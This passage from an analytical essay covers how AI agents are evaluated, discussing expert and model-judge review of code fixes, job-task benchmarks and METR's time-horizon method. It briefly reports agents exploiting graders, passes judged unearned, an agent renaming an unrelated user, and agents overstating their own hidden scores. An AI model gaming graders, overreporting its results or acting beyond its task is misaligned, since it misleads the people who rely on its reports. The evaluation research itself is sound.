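METR's 68% baseline suggests that experts often disagree about what is good enough. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. Three of the researchers, each using their own rubric, judged 52 AI-written bug fixes that had passed their tests. Their agreement was poor (κ = 0.31). They disagreed about the cause of a bug and whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and sometimes they disagreed because one of them had misunderstood the code.

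The three then agreed on a common rubric format that covered the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Three new reviewers who used the same rubrics in this format reached a κ of 0.66. Much of the disagreement between experts therefore seems to come from unstated standards, which a benchmark's designers can write down.

Even with shared rubrics, the reviewers were unanimous on only 70% of a second sample of 115 fixes. The most common cause of disagreement was that a reviewer had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. After discussion, they accepted 44 of the 115 fixes (38%). This is close to the raw 39% in METR's study, though the agents, bugs and standards were different.

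A rubric can also make a test too strict. When a language model drafted rubrics from the known fix for each bug, Shi and colleagues had to edit 44 of 50. They mostly deleted requirements that a good fix didn't need to meet. In ten cases, the draft rubric favoured solutions that resembled the known fix.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI can also affect their verdicts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how readily they would accept changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human one, and 21 were more willing. The survey measured stated attitudes rather than real decisions, and some of the suspicion may be justified. Still, the results are a good reason to hide from reviewers who wrote a change, as METR did in 2026 but not in 2025.

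It is hard to blind reviewers completely. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised old human changes from their own projects, or guessed from the style of some code that a model had written it. If so, the human baseline could be too high and the adjusted gap too large. Using human changes that the reviewers have never seen would reduce this problem.

### Model judges in place of experts

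Expert review is expensive, and people have to repeat it for every new agent. With a rubric, they do most of the work once, at the start. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, over 6,000 hours in total, but tests and a language model can now grade any number of agents.

Rubrics can also be cheap if a model writes them. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore each project and write the criteria, typically for $0.25 per task. A second model then graded each change for half a cent. Changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests scored higher than changes that failed on the same task about 83% of the time. The method is useful where a project has no tests, but this result doesn't show that the rubrics capture what maintainers see and tests miss.

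Three other studies show how often a model judge makes each kind of error on changes that had already passed automatic checks. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the edited rubrics and compared its verdicts with their own. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 changes to Django and used stronger tests as the standard.

The third study concerns Mathlib, a large library of mathematical theorems. A computer checks the proofs, so reviewers mainly consider whether a contribution is general, readable and consistent with the rest of the library. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, collected 3,687 contributions that initially passed the computer's checks but changed before reviewers accepted them. They asked models to tell accepted versions from versions that contributors later revised or reviewers never accepted.

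| Judge | Standard | Bad work it failed to reject | Good work it failed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with edited rubrics | Google reviewers' consensus | 31% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | Stronger tests | 45% | 6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Mathlib's decisions | 88% | 8% |

All three judges were too lenient. Gemini accepted 55% of the Google fixes, while the human reviewers accepted 38%. Codex did little better on Mathlib than a judge that approves everything, although some of the versions it approved may have needed only small changes. Xie and colleagues didn't have human experts do the same task, so it isn't clear how well a person could do with the same information.

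The Claude result may understate the judge's accuracy. For 32 of the 55 changes classed as wrong, the bug report may not require what the stronger test checks, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers, Shen and Zhang, also work for a company whose product uses such reviewers. With those reservations, the judge is worth its price of about 12 cents a review. If one change in six is wrong, the review raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83% to 91%.

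Experts can concentrate on the cases where model judges disagree. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, two model judges rated each of 353 repairs from 0 to 100. An expert examined the 41 repairs on which the ratings differed by more than 20 points and found 29 incomplete. Among 100 repairs that had passed the tests, the expert judged eight incomplete. That is a minimum, because nobody checked the repairs on which the judges agreed, and both judges could have missed the same flaw.

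If experts also judged a random sample, they would catch some of these shared errors, and their verdicts could be used to estimate the judge's error rates. At Google, Gemini accepted 56.5% of a larger set of 504 fixes that had passed their tests. Correcting for the error rates in the table lowers that to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the rates come from only 115 fixes, but it is much closer to the share that Google's reviewers accepted than either Gemini's 56.5% or the tests' 100%.

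## Benchmarks built from complete pieces of work

A benchmark of bug fixes covers only one kind of work, even if expert reviewers judge whether each fix is good enough to merge. The most direct way to cover more is to take whole tasks from real jobs, give the agent the files and tools a worker would have, and grade the finished product. Researchers have built several such benchmarks since 2024, and their results differ widely. In late 2025, human graders preferred the best model's work to a professional's in 47% of comparisons on one benchmark, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects on another.

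### A simulated company

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, created an imaginary software firm and 175 tasks for an agent to do there. To choose the setting, they used O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks each one involves. They multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by the median salary, and the occupations with high totals included operations manager, software developer, financial manager and registered nurse. They excluded nursing because it is physical work, and settled on a software company because it employs people in many of the other roles.

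Twenty students, engineers and project managers wrote the tasks over two months, drawing on the O*NET lists, their own experience and suggestions from language models, rather than sampling anyone's actual work. Software engineering accounts for 69 tasks, and most of the rest are in human resources, project management, administration, data science and finance.

The agent has a browser, a code editor and a command line, along with the firm's internal sites for code, documents, planning and chat. It can message colleagues, each played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and given a name, a role and responsibilities. In one task, the agent must fill in a tax form and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

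Another task puts the agent in charge of a sprint, a short period of planned work, on a database project. The brief has five parts, and the grader awards points for each. In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent earned half of them:

| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
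| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 2 | 1 |
| Write a summary report and share it | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 1 | 0 |

The agent downloaded the code but failed to run the measurement, and it never delivered the report. Programs check most points, and a language model judges whether a report is clear and complete. The grader then combines the points into one score:

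score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

The sprint run scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0, or 25%. Ordinary partial credit would give it 50%, and all-or-nothing grading would give it zero. A manager would have an updated plan and informed colleagues, but would still have to write the report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the 2025 results, finishing 30.3% of the tasks with an average score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of the points on an average task, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. Someone reporting the same runs could therefore accurately give 30%, 39% or 48%, depending on how they count unfinished work.

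The agents did better on software engineering than on administration and finance, although many people would find it easier to collect figures from colleagues and enter them in a spreadsheet than to write software. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because developers have concentrated on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data. Companies keep most administrative records private. A high coding score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do clerical work, even when that work seems simpler.

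Some failures had more to do with the harness than with the model. A welcome message on the document site blocked an agent that read pages as text, because it couldn't close the message. Other failures are harder to blame on the harness. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right colleague on the chat site, so it renamed a different user.

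Xu and colleagues did not test people on the tasks, so it is unclear how far 30% falls below what a new employee would achieve. They also warn against using the benchmark to predict whether agents could take over a whole job, since it covers only some of the tasks in each occupation.

### Blind comparison with professionals

GDPval grades a model by having experts compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer benchmark, reports that GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that the professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and that graders preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1, then the leading model, in 47% of cases.

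A 47% preference rate does not mean that the model completed 47% of the tasks, because graders may prefer the better of two poor spreadsheets or reject a usable one when the professional's is slightly clearer. The rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work is. A model that narrowly loses half its comparisons could be a useful assistant, while one that loses them because it invents figures would need constant checking.

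The rule for counting ties also affects the score. If two workers are equally good and graders call a fifth of their comparisons ties, each worker wins 40% of the time but scores 60% when ties count as successes. Readers need to know which rule applies before taking a score of 50% to mean that a model equals a professional.

Windfall Trust argues that GDPval shows models approaching professional quality only when they receive detailed instructions for self-contained tasks. Someone has to write those instructions, and in many jobs doing so is much of the skill. Claude Opus 4.1 is also several generations old, so the 47% is best read as a 2025 result, not an estimate of what models can do now.

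### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from work that clients paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder reports in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* that they came from 358 verified freelancers and have a total value of $144,000.

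Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance projects because each is a complete piece of work with a clear brief and a price. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The average price was higher, about $600, because some projects were far larger than most.

Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. The agent received a reference photo and a table of measurements. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether the agent's are at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

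On the ring project, Claude Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional. On an architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, but evaluators could discover this only by opening the file. A model judge missed enough problems of this kind to give GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure.

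The best results up to July 2026, with the number of projects calculated from each rate, were:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder reported a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and that the rate would be 14.6% if all the missing attempts failed. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so it probably includes the missing projects. With 240 projects, the margin of error puts the rate between about 12% and 21%.

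The improvement came partly from changes to the test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a tool for operating them by mouse and keyboard. A second agent criticised each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Earlier models might also have done better under these conditions, in which case their low scores understated their ability. Rerunning Claude Opus 4.6 in the new setup would show how much its score had understated its ability.

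Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it is more expensive to run. If it had spent the full amount every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, more than the average price of hiring the professional. The real cost was probably lower, since the Center set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the one product in six that is good enough.

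### Everyday requests in untidy workspaces

ShellBench, announced on 24 November 2026, bases its tasks most closely on what people ask agents to do. Koc and colleagues started with about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants, from users who had agreed to share them for research. A program grouped similar requests, and a language model examined the 250 largest groups and wrote a typical scenario for each of the 233 that made sense. Developers then turned scenarios into 100 tasks, and four people other than the developer reviewed each task.

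The median request is 43 words, but the median workspace holds 188 files. Some of the files are out of date or contradict each other, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. A rubric for 90 of the tasks lists 721 criteria. More than half concern safety, such as not revealing private information in a reply. The agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task.

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows Marlowe Bistro as open, but according to an email it is closed that evening for a private event. Baan Thai has a table, but at a more distant branch. The agent must recommend one restaurant, explain why the others that almost fit don't work, and name the files it relied on for the budget and the timing.

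The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but passed all nine checks in only 220 (26%). Another 518 attempts failed only because the agents didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, 87% would have passed. The files were part of the request, so the grader is right to check for them. Nearly every answer would satisfy a user who only wanted a restaurant, but someone approving a payment might need the files as evidence.

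Averaged over five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 62.5%, followed closely by Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, but at its highest effort it passed 66.4%, more than any other model. Most models improved with more effort, so a user who pays for it can expect somewhat higher pass rates than these averages.

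The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, notes that a language model judged each attempt once, so some of this variation may come from the judge.

People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with 94% of the criteria it passed but only 80% of those it failed. A single wrongly failed criterion can fail a whole task, so these errors may lower the scores, while wrong passes may raise them. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole tasks, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

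Weak grading can also greatly inflate scores on complete tasks, as it did on Agents' Last Exam, where Scale AI's audit classed nearly half of Fable 5's passes as unearned.

### Engineering projects that take hours

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tests longer work. Experts in software, machine learning, physical engineering and scientific computing wrote its 26 tasks, which have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. In one, an agent must design an electric aircraft. It gets a working design to start from, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, and can measure parts and make a few practice flights. A simulator that the agent can't use then flies the submitted design in 34 conditions.

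There is no pass mark. Each task has a baseline b, which is the score of the starting design, and a ceiling c, which is an estimate of the best attainable result. A result r is converted with the formula:

score = (r − b) / (c − b), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. On average, Fable 5.2 gets a little more than halfway from the starting point to the estimated ceiling. This doesn't mean that it completes 54.6% of engineering projects or that its work is 54.6% as good as an engineer's. Only one of 112 attempts at the aircraft task reached the ceiling, but many human engineers might not reach it either.

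Cole and colleagues also measured how far an agent's own testing overstates the quality of its work. For 21 of the tasks, they graded each solution both on the cases the agent could test and on hidden ones. Scores averaged across models were 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The agents overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points.

The selection of tasks, however, makes the agents look worse. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged at least two thirds of the way to the ceiling. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 were included in the benchmark. The researchers say that the low scores partly result from this process and don't represent typical engineering work. Publishing the agents' scores on the rejected tasks would give a better idea of how they do on other work.

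This selection may also affect the ranking. Cole and colleagues judged difficulty with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so the benchmark underrepresents tasks that those four models do well. Fable 5.2 was not used in the selection, which could explain some of its ten-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the scores disagree

The percentages from these benchmarks measure different things:

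| Benchmark | Source of tasks | What the agent is given | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Researchers, guided by job statistics | Explicit steps and colleagues to ask | Passing every checkpoint | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | Detailed instructions | Experts prefer it to a professional's work | 47% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | The client's brief and files | Work at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
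| ShellBench | Requests to personal assistants | A short request and many files | Meeting every requirement | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OWE-Bench | Engineering experts | A goal, a starting solution and test cases | No pass mark; progress towards a ceiling | 54.6% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

An agent can earn a respectable score from partial credit alone, even if it fails the task. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave agents some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Yet when Hong later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work, neither met the standard for an employee. Both results can be right, because an agent can meet two thirds of the requirements on every task without finishing a single task.

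Interpreting a score also depends on the human standard. The Remote Labor Index compares an agent with a professional whose work a client paid for, and GDPval with an experienced member of the occupation. Professionals don't always produce acceptable work, as METR found when maintainers rejected about a third of human code changes that projects had already merged. ShellBench requires a system to meet every criterion on its own list, and without human scores nobody can tell how often a careful human assistant would do so. A 62.5% pass rate would be close to human performance if people passed 70%, but far below it if they passed 98%.

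Benchmarks also differ in which hard-to-grade tasks they leave out. Most of TheAgentCompany's grading is automatic, so Xu and colleagues chose fairly straightforward tasks and left out creative ones such as proposing a new product or designing a system. OWE-Bench covers only work whose quality a program can measure. The Remote Labor Index uses paid human graders, so it can include animation and interior design, where a client's judgement is the only real test.

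Leaving out work that is hard to check probably raises scores, because developers can more easily train models on tasks that can be graded automatically. The difficulty filter in OWE-Bench lowers scores. A score from a benchmark that uses both kinds of selection can't be used to predict how well an agent would do on a random day's work.

The amount of context in the brief is another likely reason for the gap between GDPval's 47% and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5%. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance clients often leave things unsaid. But the work also differs, because many of the freelance projects require software for 3D modelling, video editing or other graphical work, which is difficult for agents to operate. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same agent the same freelance projects twice, once with the client's brief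 and once with a fuller version written by the professional who did the job.

### What complete tasks still leave out

An agent with perfect scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents (a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks) might still be unable to hold a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to show that an agent could automate a whole profession.

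Unlike in real work, the brief in these benchmarks never changes. A real client might see the first drawing of a ring and ask for a larger stone, or a manager might cancel a sprint halfway through. A fixed brief can make a test too easy, but the lack of contact with the client can also make it too hard. The agent has to submit its work without asking any questions. A freelancer whose first version of the ring has the wrong prongs usually gets a chance to fix them, but an agent on the Remote Labor Index gets no comments from the client.

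Unlike the other benchmarks, TheAgentCompany gives the agent colleagues to consult, but they are easier to deal with than real ones. A language model playing the finance director answers every message and has no other work to do. An agent that performs well on this benchmark may still struggle to get an answer from someone on holiday, or to notice that a colleague is mistaken.

The agent also doesn't have to deal with the later consequences of its work, because each run ends soon after it submits its product. It never has to find a file that it put in the wrong folder a month earlier, for example, or repair an aircraft after a hard landing. The hidden conditions in OWE-Bench come closest to including these consequences, because they show how a design performs after the agent has finished it.

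ShellBench's safety criteria cover some possible consequences of an agent's mistakes, but the benchmark doesn't simulate them. In 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, the agent failed at least one safety criterion. On one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the agent's plan didn't account for collecting a child from school. Koc and colleagues point out that these failures don't represent children actually left waiting, and that the rubric doesn't measure how serious each failure would be. A benchmark that simulated the rest of the day could show which mistakes someone would notice in time.

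Fixing these omissions would make a test more realistic but harder to repeat, because no two runs would go the same way. A practical compromise would be to keep the current tasks and add a second stage to some of them, in which a client asks for a change or someone finds a problem in the first version. The second stage would test whether an agent can continue a piece of work, and would let agents earn credit when their first attempt needs only a small correction.

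### How quickly low scores can rise

A low score on a new benchmark is a poor predictor of scores the following year. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o finished 8.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model using a newer version of the same harness, finished 30.3%. On OWE-Bench, Fable 5.1 scored 29.1% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 54.6%, although the selection of tasks probably exaggerates that difference.

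The Remote Labor Index shows that a slow start can mislead even the people who run a benchmark. In Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, published on 17 June 2026, Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag said that agents were still completing less than 5% of the projects after six months and that she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump." Less than a month later, the best completion rate was about 16%.

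Sudden jumps are likely when a product has to meet many requirements at once. Suppose a freelance project has ten, and an agent meets each with the same independent probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 93% | 48% |

Raising the success rate on each requirement from 70% to 83% makes completed projects more than five times as common. Before that, an agent can improve at most parts of the work for a long time while its completion rate hardly changes. Publishing the share of requirements met alongside the completion rate would reveal this progress and give earlier warning of a jump, while the completion rate would still show how much work an agent can finish alone.

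The 15.8% figure is probably out of date, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The current rate could be much higher, but only a new evaluation by human judges can establish it. Sehwag's description of the agents as able to do parts of most projects but rarely the whole may still be true.

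## Measuring agents by how long the task takes a person

Scores on ShellBench and the Remote Labor Index have no common unit. METR's time horizon provides one by expressing an agent's results as task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The same scale covers a 2019 model that barely manages single commands and a 2026 model that writes whole programs, so forecasters use it more than any other score to judge how fast agents are improving.

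### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes about an hour. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

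METR first timed professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, on most of the tasks. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so attempts of one and four hours average two hours rather than two and a half. Each agent then made about eight attempts at each task, and a program graded them. When the program gives a score instead of a pass or fail, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

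Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The researchers fit h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall each time t doubles.

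Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. The log-odds are 0 at 50% success and 1.39 at 80%, so reaching 80% means halving the task 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.31, times. Two hours divided by 2^2.31 is about 24 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
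| 8 hours | 23% |

With a slope of 1.2, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 54 minutes. Two agents with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a lot in how well they handle shorter tasks.

### The original result and the revised tasks

In the 2025 results, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but grew about as fast. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029.

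The researchers were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's time horizon. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a sample that happens to be easy for models raises every model's horizon but hardly changes the growth rate.

In January, METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also dropped 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the grader had errors or agents could easily exploit it. The 50% horizons, in minutes with 95% intervals, moved as follows:

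| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR has estimated o3's time horizon at 94, 110 and 121 minutes at different times, all well within the margin of error. The revision had a larger effect on the recent trend. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of this acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

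The January figures for recent models are also slightly too high because of a mistake in how METR fitted the curves. Fixing it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. In a research note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry used this as an example of a wider problem, that results depend more on choices like how to fit the curves when models approach the top of the suite.

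### Models that have outrun the tasks

Researchers can find where success falls to 50% only with tasks the agent often fails, and METR is running out of them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take under four minutes and 94% of those between 16 minutes and about an hour. These results give almost no indication of whether the model's horizon is 10 hours or 50. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for that horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

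In May, METR estimated that the best public models of February and March could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours with 50% success, with an interval of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For 80% success, the estimate was about an hour and a half, with an interval of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The second interval is much narrower, probably because the suite has plenty of tasks around that length.

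Since adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in its test suite take a person about 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

The forum post asks why METR doesn't simply pay for more long tasks. METR staff replied that money isn't the only obstacle, because timing people on the existing tasks took several researcher-years and few jobs of 16 hours or more are fully self-contained. METR and Epoch AI built a set of longer programming tasks, MirrorCode, but models seem to have mastered part of it while it was still in development.

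METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 40 hours to a working month in a little over seven months, about two years ahead of the 2025 paper's central estimate. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less reliable than the two hours METR once reported for o3.

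For the strongest models, METR now uses other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

### Messiness

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and most leave out much of what makes ordinary work awkward. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, an unfamiliar kind of problem, or an environment that changes while the agent works. They scored their longer tasks on these factors and compared tasks of similar length.

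Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the tidier ones, but they improved at about the same rate on both. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

Shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks would matter less to a forecaster than to someone who wants to use an agent today. If every horizon were a tenth as long on real work, an agent with a measured horizon of ten hours would have a horizon of only one hour. A forecast that ignored this would predict each milestone about 14 months too early, assuming horizons keep growing at the rate measured since 2023.

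The comparison covers only a limited range of messiness, because a program can grade even the messiest of these tasks. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on all the work needed to automate a software engineer's job. They also read 63 failed runs. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32 but gave up early in half. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

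The November update includes tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI systems for METR's own research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, and that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. So models are improving on judgment tasks too, but there are too few such tasks to tell whether progress is as fast as in programming.

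### Whose hours

METR's professionals knew their fields but were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues compared times for some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A task at the edge of a two-hour horizon might therefore take someone who knows the code well 7 to 24 minutes.

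METR responds by advising readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. That is a fair reply, but it means a manager can't compare a time horizon with how long tasks take the existing team.

Other choices make horizons too short. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although a task that someone gives up on after five hours probably takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. In the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so "50% success" does not mean half of what a person achieves. Thomas Kwa, one of that study's main authors, says METR excluded the failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

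ErnestScribbler also tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and the trend itself wrong.

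Few long tasks have been timed, so recent progress is also uncertain. If METR's estimates of how long these tasks take people are consistently too high or too low, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. *BRIDGE (2026)* proposes predicting human times from models' results instead of timing more people. This would be much cheaper, but it works only if the relation between human time and difficulty for a model stays the same on longer tasks.

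### Whether the curve fits

The logistic curve can give odd results when an agent's success doesn't fall smoothly. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of tasks that take a person one to two hours but none of those that take two to four. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the failures on the longest tasks lowered the whole curve.

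METR's formula assumes that every doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated how difficulty changes with human time, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

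Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's did. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from the same results, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). This supports using the chart to compare models, even where the number of minutes is wrong. It gives less support for forecasts, since nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate for tasks that take a week or a month.

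The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The curves Ord compared for his half-life argument differ far more at 99% success than at 50%. Even METR's 80% horizons aren't fully independent estimates, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers and better results on long tasks can lower the 80% figure. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, or good agents would fail too often to have a 99% horizon.

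### Software tasks and automatic grading

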